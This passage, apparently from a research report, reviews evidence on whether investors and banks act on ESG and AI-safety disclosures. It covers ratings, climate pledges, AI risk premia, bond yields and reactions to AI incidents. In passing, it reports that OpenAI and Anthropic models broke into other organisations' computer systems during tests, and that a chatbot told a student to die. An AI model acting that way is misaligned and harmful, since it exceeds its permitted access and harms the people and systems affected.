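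Disagreement between ratings mainly put off people who held few green assets, and had a weaker effect on committed ESG investors. Using competing ratings to attract new investors would therefore work least well on the people it was meant to reach. Since the money was hypothetical, the experiment is better evidence of how people interpret ratings than of how much they would invest because of them.

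### Choices with real payouts

Seifert, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Can information provision and preference elicitation promote ESG investments?*, ran a similar test in which participants could be paid according to their choices. They recruited 871 Austrian retail investors and 1,383 members of the general population, and asked each to divide €600 among four share funds, two conventional and two sustainable. A year later, 15 randomly drawn participants received the value of their portfolio.

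All participants read the basic legal definition of ESG. The researchers randomly assigned some to also read a short text on the financial benefits of ESG investments, others to read one on the investments' effects on sustainability, and others to read both. Each text increased the share of money that participants put into the sustainable funds. Reading both had no greater effect than reading one.

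The incentive was real but small. Each participant had about a 1 in 150 chance of being paid, which makes the €600 worth about €4 on average. The four funds were identical in risk and performance, so participants gave up nothing by choosing a sustainable one. The texts promoted ESG investing in general, while a company's disclosure gives facts about that company. The experiment shows that a short explanation at the moment of choice can change which fund people buy when they give up nothing by switching, but not that they would accept lower returns or higher risk to follow its recommendation.

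### Simple ratings and long reports

Retail investors moved money when Morningstar summarized funds' sustainability in a few symbols, but Robinhood users did not respond to companies' own press releases. The simpler format may explain the difference, but the studies also differed in the source of the information and the type of investment. Morningstar is independent and rated diversified funds, while the Robinhood study covered companies' statements about themselves and trades in individual shares. Investors may have trusted Morningstar more, or found it easier to switch funds than to judge a single company. A better test of format would give some investors a rating and others a full report based on the same facts, with real money at stake.

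The Morningstar launch comes closest to that test, because much of the underlying data was available before the globes. It supports the narrower conclusion that putting existing information into a simple, visible form can make retail investors act on it. By analogy, a retail buyer of Anthropic shares who would never open a system card might notice a one-line safety rating next to the price. The percentage scores that Stelling and colleagues gave to safety frameworks could be a starting point for such a rating.

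A simple rating would also make investors depend on whoever designs it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors* reports that individual investors responded strongly when a company's ESG rating rose only because the agency had changed its method. Institutional investors appeared indifferent to such changes. If retail investors treated AI safety ratings the same way, a change in the scoring rules could attract them to a developer whose models had become no safer.

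## Banks' climate statements and their loans

A bank negotiates directly with the company it lends to, so it can act on what it learns without waiting for a share price to move. Many banks publish claims about how sustainably they lend, and researchers have compared these claims with confidential loan records kept by European authorities. Their evidence is about climate change rather than AI safety.

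### How information enters a loan

A bank that dislikes what a borrower discloses can refuse the loan. It can also lend less, demand more collateral (assets it may seize if the borrower defaults) or insist on a shorter maturity, which lets it stop lending sooner. A covenant in the loan agreement can require the borrower to report accidents or keep a licence.

The bank can also change the price. The interest rate on a company loan is usually a market reference rate plus a spread, and the spread has to cover at least the loss the bank expects:

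expected loss per year = probability of default × fraction of the loan lost in a default

Suppose a company borrowing $1 billion has a 1% chance of defaulting each year, and the bank would lose 40% of the loan in a default. The bank's expected loss is 40 basis points a year. If an environmental report persuades the bank that future fines raise the chance of default to 1.25%, the expected loss rises to 50 basis points. If the bank passes on the difference, the borrower pays an extra $1 million a year.

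A lender earns only its interest and fees however well the borrower does, so it has more reason than a shareholder to worry about bad outcomes. But this gives it a reason to care about pollution only if the pollution threatens repayment. A bank that worries about its own reputation may prefer to refuse the loan, since charging a higher rate would still associate it with the borrower.

### "Glossy green" banks

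In *"Glossy Green" Banks*, Giannetti, Jasova and colleagues (2024) measured how much large euro-area banks write about sustainable lending. They collected 1,397 annual reports, sustainability reports and similar documents covering 2014 to 2020, split them into paragraphs and gave them to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. They told the model to pretend to be an investor and judge whether the bank's lending policies were environmentally sustainable, answering yes, no or unknown. A bank's score each year was the percentage of words in its reports that were in "yes" paragraphs, and the average was about 4.5%. The researchers called the top fifth of banks each year "high environmental reporters".

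The researchers matched these scores for 101 banking groups to AnaCredit, a confidential register of euro-area company loans above €25,000. They classed an industry as "brown", or polluting, if it was in the top fifth for greenhouse gas emissions relative to the value it produced, as oil refining, electricity and air travel were. To separate banks' choices from companies' demand for credit, they compared loans to companies in the same industry, country and year. In some tests, they compared loans from different banks to the same company.

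High environmental reporters lent 3.3% more to companies in polluting industries than other banks did. They didn't charge these companies higher interest rates or give them shorter loans, and they were no more likely to end the relationship. They did start more relationships with companies in green industries, but these were so small that polluting industries still received a larger share of the high reporters' new lending and green industries a smaller share.

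Giannetti and colleagues found no sign that the banks were financing their customers' efforts to become cleaner. If anything, these banks lent less to polluting companies with high research spending and to companies with formal emissions targets. The borrowers' emissions did not fall over the next three years, but few companies had emissions data, so that test could easily have missed an improvement.

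The extra credit went mainly to existing customers, especially those with heavy debts or too little profit to cover their interest comfortably. Cutting off such a company could push it into default and force the bank to record a loss. The pattern was also stronger for small borrowers, whose loans outsiders can rarely see.

These results don't show that the language caused the lending, and Giannetti and colleagues don't claim it did. Banks that wrote more about sustainability already had larger exposures to polluting industries, and may have written more because investors were asking about those loans. The score also doesn't measure whether any particular statement was false. ING, a Dutch bank, reported in 2020 that it had cut its direct exposure to coal-fired power plants by 43%. A bank can truthfully report a cut like that while lending more to refineries or airlines. Still, an investor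 who relied on the amount of green language to find a bank with fewer polluting borrowers would have chosen badly.

The gap between banks' climate statements and their lending was about the same whether or not an external auditor had checked the sustainability report. Giannetti and colleagues cite other research suggesting that auditors have little expertise in sustainability. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI developers would need technical expertise to do better.

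Giannetti and colleagues published the study in *Management Science* in April 2026. In the published abstract, they state the main result more cautiously, writing that these banks had no lower environmental impact and "if anything" lent more to polluters. They add that the banks didn't require more collateral from polluters.

### Banks that joined the net-zero alliance

A pledge with targets commits a bank to more than favourable language does. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) studied members of the Net Zero Banking Alliance, which formed in April 2021. Members promise to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050, and must set targets for 2030 or sooner in the sectors where they can have the most impact. Of the 331 banking groups in the euro-area register, 34 joined, and the study compared them with the other 297. Twenty-four members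 had set sector targets, mostly in power generation, oil and gas, and transport.

Members had average assets of €446 billion, against about €30 billion for the other banks, so the two groups might have lent differently anyway. The researchers therefore compared changes within each bank:

effect of joining = (change in lending to targeted sectors − change in lending to other sectors) at members − the same difference at non-members

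Suppose members cut lending to oil companies by 4% and raise other lending by 1%, a difference of −5 percentage points. If non-members show the same difference, joining had no effect, even though members can truthfully report a cut. Sastry and colleagues reported much the same pattern in an earlier version of the paper. Banks with a commitment reduced credit in the sectors they targeted, but no differently from banks without one.

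The strictest test in the 2024 version compared loans from different banks to the same company. In that test, members' lending to targeted sectors rose by an estimated 1.2% relative to the comparison. The 95% confidence interval excludes a cut of more than 2.7%. Members also became about 3 percentage points more likely to start lending to a new company in those sectors.

The results for mining, which here includes coal, oil and gas extraction, are less precise. The same-company test is consistent with anything from a 13% cut in lending to a 12% increase. But most of these banks' mining loans go to companies outside the euro area, and the figures for worldwide lending rule out a cut of more than 4%.

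Interest rates on loans to targeted sectors fell by an estimated 2 basis points, and the data rule out a rise of more than 5. For mining companies, the strictest estimate is a rise of 24 basis points, with a confidence interval from −7 to 55. Sastry and colleagues conclude that commitments had no meaningful effect on loan prices. The evidence supports this conclusion well for the targeted sectors but less well for mining, where a rise of 24 basis points would add $2.4 million a year to the interest on a $1 billion loan.

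The members' borrowers did not become more likely to set emissions targets. For 844 companies in the EU's carbon market, which requires them to monitor their emissions, the estimated effect was a fall of about 1%. The confidence interval runs from a 7% fall to a 5% rise, which rules out a large increase but not a modest one.

The data end in 2023, about two years after most members joined, and many older loans had not come up for renewal. A slow withdrawal could therefore be missing from the data, but that doesn't explain why members took on new customers in the sectors they had set targets for. Kacperczyk and Peydró, whose own study found a larger effect, cite a 2026 version of the paper and describe its evidence of changes in lending as limited.

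Members' ESG ratings rose by more than half a notch after the alliance began, where one notch is the step from AA to AAA. This comparison covers only members, so other banks' ratings may have risen too. If the pledge caused the rise, members gained better ratings without lending any differently from their competitors.

### Evidence that banks cut credit

Kacperczyk and Peydró (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, which examines earlier pledges by 27 banks. The banks had joined the Science Based Targets initiative, a scheme that sets and checks emissions targets. The paper's August 2026 revision, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, covers 2,216 companies worldwide between 2013 and 2018. All had syndicated loans, which a group of banks makes jointly, usually to a large borrower.

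The researchers identified which companies had borrowed from the committed banks between 2000 and 2012, before any bank had made a pledge. They then tested whether the high emitters among those companies lost credit once their bank committed. A company whose emissions were one standard deviation higher, or roughly fifteen times as high, had 5.5% less total debt afterwards, relative to companies without such a bank. Bank debt fell by 10.4%, while other debt did not detectably change.

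The cuts in lending appear to result from the banks' own decisions. Loan records show that banks with climate commitments were less likely than other banks to join a loan to the same high-emitting company at the same time. When they did join, they lent normal amounts. Interest costs for these companies also rose, but this effect was weaker. The cuts remained after the researchers controlled for financial risk, and loan maturities did not change, which suggests that the banks were responding partly to pressure from investors and customers.

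Direct emissions, from sources a company owns or controls, had a significant effect, but emissions from purchased energy and from suppliers did not. Direct emissions are easier to observe and to attribute to one company, so the banks seem to have acted on the information they could most easily check.

The companies that lost credit invested less and shrank, but their emissions did not fall. Their environmental ratings improved, mainly because they communicated more, but committed banks kept cutting credit to them. These lenders apparently used information about a borrower's emissions and discounted its publicity.

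The link to the pledges themselves is less certain. The scheme at first gave guidance mainly on banks' own operations, and did not finalise a framework for loan portfolios until 2022. ING joined in June 2015 but announced only in September 2018 that it would steer its €500 billion loan book towards the Paris climate goal. Kacperczyk and Peydró argue that banks began changing their lending when they joined, but joining may have been one sign of a wider policy change rather than its cause. The fall in oil prices around 2015 is a less likely explanation, because the results hold when oil and gas companies are excluded.

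*Walking the Talk?* (2025) also found that banks that had signed international climate initiatives reported greener lending practices, based on surveys of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Separate surveys of 4,719 companies showed that those borrowing from these banks were more likely to make green investments. The bankers were describing their own banks, so they may have exaggerated. The evidence from borrowers is stronger because it doesn't rely on the bankers' answers, but greener companies may simply choose greener banks.

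### Higher rates for polluters

Several studies that Kacperczyk and Peydró cite find that banks charge higher interest to companies more exposed to carbon risk, but the difference can be tiny. According to Sastry and colleagues, Altavilla and others found that banks with climate commitments charged 1.55 basis points more to companies whose emissions intensity was one standard deviation higher, or $155,000 a year on a $1 billion loan.

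Giannetti and colleagues also found that companies in polluting industries paid higher interest rates on average and received shorter loans. This is compatible with the "glossy green" result, because banks in general seem to treat these borrowers as riskier, and the banks that write most about sustainability don't treat them more strictly than the rest. The paper also cites research by Ivanov and others, which found that polluters received more restrictive loans where regulation raised their costs, making emissions relevant to whether they could repay.

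### Why the studies disagree

The three main studies used different pledges, borrowers and years.

| | Giannetti and colleagues | Sastry and colleagues | Kacperczyk and Peydró |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank did | Wrote a lot about sustainable lending | Joined the Net Zero Banking Alliance | Joined the Science Based Targets initiative |
| Years of lending | 2014–2020 | 2018–2023 | 2013–2018 |
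| Borrowers | Euro-area companies of all sizes | Euro-area companies of all sizes, plus worldwide totals by sector | Companies worldwide with syndicated loans |
| Main measure of pollution | Industry emissions | Sectors the bank had targeted, and mining | Company's direct emissions |
| Credit to polluters | 3.3% higher | No detectable change | Bank debt 10.4% lower per standard deviation |

Giannetti and colleagues think the type of loan explains much of the disagreement. Investors and regulators can easily see syndicated loans, so a bank risks its reputation by lending to a polluter that way. But such loans make up less than 15% of lenders' portfolios in the data Sastry and colleagues used. A bank could therefore withdraw from these visible loans and keep lending to smaller polluters. This fits the stronger "glossy green" pattern among small borrowers, but it can't be the whole explanation.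 When Giannetti and colleagues used emissions data that exist only for large companies, some tests still showed that banks that reported more also lent more to heavy emitters, though the stricter tests showed no clear difference.

Kacperczyk and Peydró put more weight on timing. The banks in their study committed before such pledges became common, when joining was more likely to reflect a real intention. By the time the net-zero alliance formed, a large bank may have joined because its competitors had. Timing may also help explain why their results differ from those of Giannetti and colleagues, who found a gap between banks' language and their lending that became statistically significant only in 2018, the last year of Kacperczyk and Peydró's data.

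How the studies measure lending also matters. A bank that moves its lending from a dirty power company to a cleaner one reduces the emissions it finances without changing its total lending to the power sector. Kacperczyk and Peydró could detect such a move, which the sector comparisons would miss. However, many company emissions figures are voluntary reports or estimates, which weakens the data. Applying all three measures of commitment to the same loans would show how much each difference matters.

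The precision of a bank's promise may also matter. Green and Vallée, cited by Kacperczyk and Peydró, found that explicit policies to stop financing coal reduced lending to coal companies. But even specific policies need enforcement. Haushalter and others, cited by Sastry and colleagues, found no withdrawal by banks from companies that mine coal by removing mountaintops.

On balance, the evidence suggests that banks' climate statements have a limited effect on their lending. Some banks that made commitments early withdrew credit from large companies with high emissions, but banks that pledged later or used green language did not reliably lend less to polluters. If lenders treat AI safety the same way, they are most likely to act on it in large, visible loans to AI developers.

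### Loans tied to a sustainability target

A sustainability-linked loan contract specifies how non-financial information will change the loan's price. The borrower and bank choose a measure, such as emissions or workplace injuries, and set a target for each year. The contract can lower the spread if the borrower meets the target, raise it if the borrower misses, or do both. The borrower can usually spend the money on anything, whereas a green loan pays for particular projects.

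Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at a spread of 150 basis points, with a step of 5 basis points in either direction:

annual change in interest = $1,000,000,000 × 0.0005 = $500,000

The company pays $14.5 million a year in spread if it meets the target and $15.5 million if it misses, so meeting the target saves it $1 million a year. If meeting the target costs $3 million a year and brings no other benefit, it is cheaper for the company to miss it. If the loan is a credit line and the company has drawn only a fifth of it, the saving on the spread falls to $200,000 a year.

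The value of the contract also depends on how ambitious the target is. A company whose emissions are already falling by 4% a year will have cut them by about 11.5% after three years. A three-year target of 10% would earn it a discount for carrying on as before. A target of 20% would require new effort, but the company might decide that the discount isn't worth the cost. To judge how ambitious the target is, an outsider needs to know the borrower's emissions record and existing plans, as well as the target and the size of the discount.

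The borrower and the bank may both prefer an easy sustainability target. The borrower gets cheaper credit and favourable publicity, and the bank can count the loan towards its sustainable lending. A banker whose bonus depends on the volume of such loans has little reason to argue for a harder target. A change in the interest rate is therefore weak evidence that the loan changed the borrower's conduct. Better evidence would be that the company improved faster than it had before the loan, and faster than similar companies with ordinary loans.

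## Whether share prices include a premium for AI risk

Unlike banks, which write their charge for risk into the loan contract, shareholders never state the premium they require. Researchers have to infer it from the average returns of the shares most exposed to the risk.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether US share prices include a premium for AI risk. The preprint measures that risk through newspaper coverage, so it cannot show whether investors read safety disclosures.

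### From newspaper articles to portfolios

Shen searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a word such as "danger" or "threat". A topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, found 18 topics in these articles. Shen kept the 14 topics in which at least five of the 20 most typical articles discussed a real or possible harm from AI. Shen then compared each topic's vocabulary with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into seven domains, and gave the topic a weight in each domain it resembled.

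This produced a daily news score for each domain that received any weight. The score rises when the newspaper publishes more articles on a domain's topics, or articles that concentrate on them more heavily. Prices should already reflect the coverage investors expected, so Shen used only the surprise, which is the day's score minus a forecast based on the day before. A regression then estimated how each share responds to these surprises:

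daily return = a + β × news surprise + effect of ordinary factors + unexplained part

Here β is the share's sensitivity to the news. A share with a positive β tends to rise when coverage is unexpectedly heavy. The ordinary factors include the market's movement and differences in company size and profitability, which researchers already know are related to returns.

At the end of every month, Shen estimated β from the previous three months of trading, sorted the shares into five portfolios by β, and recorded each portfolio's return in the following month. For example, if the highest-β portfolio earns 1.2% and the lowest-β portfolio earns 0.8%, the gap is 0.4 percentage points. If the ordinary factors predict that the highest-β portfolio would earn 0.1 points less than the lowest, the unexplained gap is 0.5 points. Alpha is the average unexplained gap over many months. A reliable alpha suggests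 that investors earn a premium for holding the more sensitive shares.

### A premium for policy news

Four domains produced a usable score: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only misinformation had a consistent premium. After adjustment for ordinary factors, the shares most sensitive to misinformation risk earned 0.49% to 0.57% more a month (roughly 6% to 7% a year) than the least sensitive.

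A second test used the sensitivities of about 3,700 companies at a time to predict their returns the next month. The estimated premium for misinformation was positive and statistically significant in all 30 versions, while none of the 90 estimates for the other three domains was significant. The misinformation premium also appears in data that end in November 2022, so the surge in AI coverage after ChatGPT's release cannot fully explain it.

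The portfolio evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Before adjustment, the gap was 0.43% a month with a t-statistic of 1.52, below the roughly 2 that researchers usually want. Shen calculated 75 alphas for misinformation, using different ways of estimating sensitivity and adjusting returns, and only 24 were significant at the lenient 10% level.

The difference in sensitivity (β) between the top and bottom portfolios also fell from about 0.09 when Shen formed them to about 0.004 the following month, when the shares earned the returns. Most of the original difference was apparently noise. Shares that hardly respond to the news should earn almost no premium for that sensitivity, so something else about these companies may explain part of their returns.

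"Misinformation" is also a misleading name for what Shen measured. The score comes from a single topic that covers elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. It peaks mainly on policy news, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, US executive orders and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets a high score as good news because it tends to mean clearer rules. On this reading, shares that rise with the score do badly when policy is uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them. The companies most sensitive to the score also tend to invest more. This fits the explanation, since earlier research found that companies invest less when policy is uncertain.

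The explanation assumes that a high score is good news. If a high score meant that AI had become more dangerous, a share that rose with it would work like insurance, and investors should accept a lower return on it. Shen's hypothesis did not predict the direction of the premium, and the policy explanation came after the results. The study is therefore tentative evidence that investors care about AI regulation. If they do, a law requiring safety frameworks could affect share prices through the cost and clarity of its rules, even if no investor read the frameworks.

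The domain closest to the subject of those frameworks is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which covers both unreliable systems and severe failures that could affect the whole economy. None of the topic model's 14 topics received any weight in this domain, so Shen had no score to test, and the study neither finds nor rules out a premium for that risk. The newspaper did cover the subject, and one article in the sample was about an AI pioneer's fear of human extinction. A better way to build a score would be to directly select articles about dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

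Even with that score, the test would have left out OpenAI and Anthropic, because Shen's sample contains only listed US companies and both were private until after the sample period. It could have detected a premium for developing dangerous systems only in companies such as Alphabet, whose share prices also depend on advertising and many other businesses.

### What annual reports give investors to price

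Investors can learn about AI risk from the news, but they need information about individual companies to judge which are most exposed. For listed companies, the risk factors in securities filings are an obvious source. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies warn in these filings of the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause.

The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used two language models to classify the incidents and filings by the 24 detailed risk types in the MIT repository, and checked samples against human judgements. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filings from both before and after the incident. The researchers counted an incident as missed if no company involved disclosed that type of risk beforehand or in its next regular filing,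 and none reported the incident separately.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's filings before and after the incident both warned about that type of harm. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but neither filing contained a warning that matched this incident.

Company filings missed half of the 1,901 incidents. They covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation and the concentration of power. The small number of risk types that companies disclose doesn't fully explain this gap. When the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, 29% of social system harms had an earlier warning, compared with 1% in the actual data.

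The likely reason is the legal test of materiality, under which harm to others matters only if it hurts the investment. A driver injured by faulty software can sue the carmaker, but people usually can't sue anyone when the public becomes less informed. However, the researchers observed only disclosures, so they cannot tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or the company failed to report the cost.

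Filings missed 68% of the incidents that began in 2022 and only 26% of those that began from January to June 2026. However, the matching criteria are loose, so one broad sentence about errors in a company's AI can count as covering every later error of that type. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general statement about the company's AI as a whole.

Companies also rarely updated their warnings to reflect an incident. In 845 cases, the filings before and after an incident both disclosed its type of risk. The company left the relevant passage unchanged in 45% of these, and in another 44% its revisions added nothing about the risk. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led to a revision that named the technology, product or harm involved. An investor comparing one year's risk factors with the next would seldom learn that anything had gone wrong. General warnings may still have some value.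 Jiang and others, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk.

Warnings can also become less useful as more companies include them. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 US annual reports for *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* and found that the share of companies mentioning AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business. If companies that hardly use AI include the same warnings as companies that depend on it, investors can't use the warnings to tell them apart.

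The researchers also read the AI warnings of 50 companies closely. The average report for 2024 had 11 sentences on legal risks from AI, 8 on competition and 5 on risks to society. Although the sample included Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and seven other large technology companies, none of the 50 mentioned dangerous AI capabilities. Meta warned that "there are significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI", a general statement that would apply to any developer. Its January 2026 report was more specific and, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, listed errors by AI agents and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system.

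Investors seem to respond to specific statements about AI in a company's business. In *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, Basnet, Elias and colleagues studied the business descriptions that US companies filed between 2005 and 2018. They classified each mention of AI as a concrete plan, a vague statement or an irrelevant reference. When a company first described a concrete plan, its market value rose relative to the value of its assets. Vague and irrelevant mentions had no effect, and companies without concrete plans lost value relative to competitors that had them.

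The companies with concrete plans also later spent more on research and filed more patents, so investors may have been responding partly to the projects themselves, which they could have learned about elsewhere. Still, the contrast between concrete and vague statements suggests that boilerplate is one reason risk factors might not affect prices. Companies also have more incentive to describe their business plans convincingly than their own dangers, because a convincing description of those dangers could lower their share price.

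### Extinction risk and interest rates

Comparing companies' share prices cannot reveal whether investors fear human extinction, because extinction would make all shares worthless. The overall level of share prices is also hard to interpret. Fear of extinction would lower it, but an expectation that AI will accelerate growth could raise or lower it, because investors should then expect higher profits but also discount future profits more heavily.

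Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in the future, or doubt that they will be alive, have less reason to save. Borrowers must then offer a higher rate to persuade them to lend. The argument rests on a standard formula, which can be written as

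r ≈ ρ + θg + δ

where:

- r is the real interest rate
- ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer to consume now instead of later
- g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person
- θ measures how strongly people want to spread their consumption evenly over time
- δ is the yearly probability of extinction

Chow and colleagues include δ within ρ, but the effect of extinction risk is easier to see if they are separate. Suppose a lender will give $100 today in return for $102 next year. If the lender comes to believe there is a 1% chance that nobody will be alive to collect, the promised repayment must rise to $102 ÷ 0.99, or about $103. An extra 1% yearly chance of extinction therefore adds about one percentage point to the interest rate.

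With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, consumption per person growing 1% a year and no extinction risk, the formula gives a real interest rate of 2%. Adding a 1% yearly extinction risk raises it to 3%. Chow and colleagues define aligned transformative AI as technology that raises the growth of world output above 30% a year. If consumption per person grew 30% a year with no extinction risk, the formula would give an interest rate of 31%.

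In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive within that time or financial markets are badly wrong about it.

Interest rates are better evidence of whether investors expect explosive growth than of whether they fear extinction. A 1% yearly chance of extinction accumulates to about 26% over 30 years but adds only about one percentage point to the interest rate. Rates can move that much for reasons unrelated to AI, such as changes in government borrowing. Investors could therefore be seriously worried about extinction, and no one could tell from the level of rates alone.

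### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Chow and colleagues use data from inflation-linked bonds and surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries to show that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher real interest rates. But ordinary changes in growth may be a poor guide to the effects of transformative AI.

One complication is uncertainty. If people don't know whether AI will make them richer or poorer, they may save more in case it makes them poorer. Under a common assumption about how growth varies, the formula becomes

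r ≈ ρ + θg + δ − ½θ² × variance of growth

If θ is 2 and AI raises the standard deviation of future growth to 10 percentage points, the last term lowers the interest rate by two points. This would offset the increase caused by an extinction risk of 2% a year.

Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that "economic growth" is not really one thing, because an economy can grow by producing more of the same goods or by inventing new ones. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a stream of new goods could keep people eager to spend in the future, however rich they became, so they would have no reason to save less now. The same holds if people care only about how much they have compared with others. In both cases faster growth would leave interest rates unchanged, but the risk of extinction would still raise them.

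A high interest rate would also be ambiguous, because it could reflect competition for control of AI as well as hopes of growth or fear of extinction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy in which AI takes over people's work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Households that are wealthier when the technology arrives control more of it, so households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand. In the model's baseline, this competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%.

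The argument also requires people to act on the prospect of extinction. Someone who borrows heavily because the world may end still has to repay the loan if it doesn't. If ordinary households ignore the danger, professional investors could in theory move interest rates by selling long-term bonds. But they would profit only if other investors became worried while there was still time to spend the money. So even an investor convinced of the danger has little reason to trade on it.

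### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in interest rates when new information about AI arrives may be more informative than the level of rates. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 12 basis points on average from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after. When the calculation was repeated 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates, only 2% to 3% of the samples produced changes as extreme for bonds of 10 to 30 years. The falls were not statistically significant over a shorter period of five days either side of a release.

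The long period helps capture information that leaks before a release, but also lets in unrelated news. The movements were of ordinary size but were downward unusually often. The researchers had expected unusually large movements in either direction.

In the formula, a falling yield can mean that investors expect slower growth or think extinction is less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, if growth expectations did not change, the average model release would have had to lower the yearly probability of "doom" or "bliss" by about 0.13 percentage points. "Bliss" is their term for growth so extreme that it ends material scarcity. Savings would be useless after either event, so we cannot tell from bond yields which one investors have in mind. We also cannot tell whether investors responded to safety information or to the model itself, since developers usually publish the system card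 and the model together.

A later version, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), covers 30 releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. This is surprising if faster progress means faster growth or greater danger, because both should raise interest rates.

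Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether falling yields mean that investors have become more pessimistic about growth. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the bond manager PIMCO, argues that AI may lower real interest rates in other ways, by leading people to save more as a precaution and by improving the outlook for government finances. Worry about AI could therefore lower yields through precautionary saving. But fear of losing a job is a reason to save more, while fear of extinction is a reason to save less, so the two effects could partly cancel out.

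The result also depends on which models researchers include. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduces the fall in yields, but finds a rise of roughly 10 basis points around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Including these releases makes the overall effect much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may expect open and closed models to affect the economy in opposite ways, but with so few releases, the difference could also be a coincidence. Checking whether the pattern holds for releases after 2025 would help to tell which.

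## Share-price reactions to AI incidents and safety announcements

A share price can react to news about one company, while a bond yield reflects expectations about a whole economy. If investors care how safely a company builds or uses AI, its shares should fall after an AI incident or when it discloses a danger they hadn't expected. An incident may immediately lead to repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. A system card usually changes only the chance of such costs. Reactions to incidents should therefore be easier to detect, and most of the evidence concerns them.

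### AI failures at listed companies

Song, Deng and Wang (2024, *Are companies better off with AI?*) examined 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures lowered the companies' value. This is evidence that investors respond when a product fails, but not that they would have responded to an earlier warning.

A much smaller study, *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), covered five US companies and found an average short-term loss of 21%. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. With only five companies, one very large loss can skew the average. These companies also had a higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flows than companies without incidents, so some of the loss may reflect other problems.

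Share-price studies leave out most AI incidents because most of the organisations involved have no share price. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed in the summer of 2026, when both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

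The listed companies with the most incidents are so large that a single incident hardly affects their value. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to filings. If a company is worth $2 trillion, an incident that costs it $200 million lowers its value by 0.01%.

It is also hard to tell when investors learned of an incident. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. Almost half of the matched incidents have only the date under which a database lists them. The rest are dated by when the harm began, which may be months before anyone outside the company knew. These dates are good enough for comparing an incident with annual reports, but not for measuring a price change over a day or two.

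The incident filings that Strauss and colleagues propose would help researchers measure share-price reactions, because each filing would have a public date. Companies would report incidents that include major service outages, systematic model failures and errors that require them to compensate or help many customers.

### Incidents the company had warned about

Share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk, according to Jiang and others' *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* (2026), a four-page article in the magazine *EFMD Global Focus*. This report takes the result second-hand from Allmendinger and colleagues, who cite it in one clause without giving the sample, the period or the size of the difference.

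One explanation is that investors lowered the price when the company disclosed the risk, so the incident surprised them less. Suppose a company is worth 100 without an incident and 90 after one. If investors think an incident has a 1% chance of happening, the price beforehand is 99.9, and it falls by 9.9 when the incident occurs. If a warning raises their estimate to 3%, the later fall is 9.7, almost the same. The warning would have to raise their estimate to 20% to reduce the fall to 8. A general statement that AI systems may make errors is unlikely to do that.

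The warning may instead have lowered the company's expected legal costs. Shareholders who lose money after an incident can sue the company for misleading them, but they are less likely to win if the company had warned them. Investors could therefore benefit from the warning after an incident even if they had never read it. *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026) reports that AI cases made up more than 40% of the shareholder class actions that Stanford Law School classed as "current trend" filings in 2025, so the legal risk is real. Research by Gordon and others found that voluntary disclosures about information security can reduce litigation costs.

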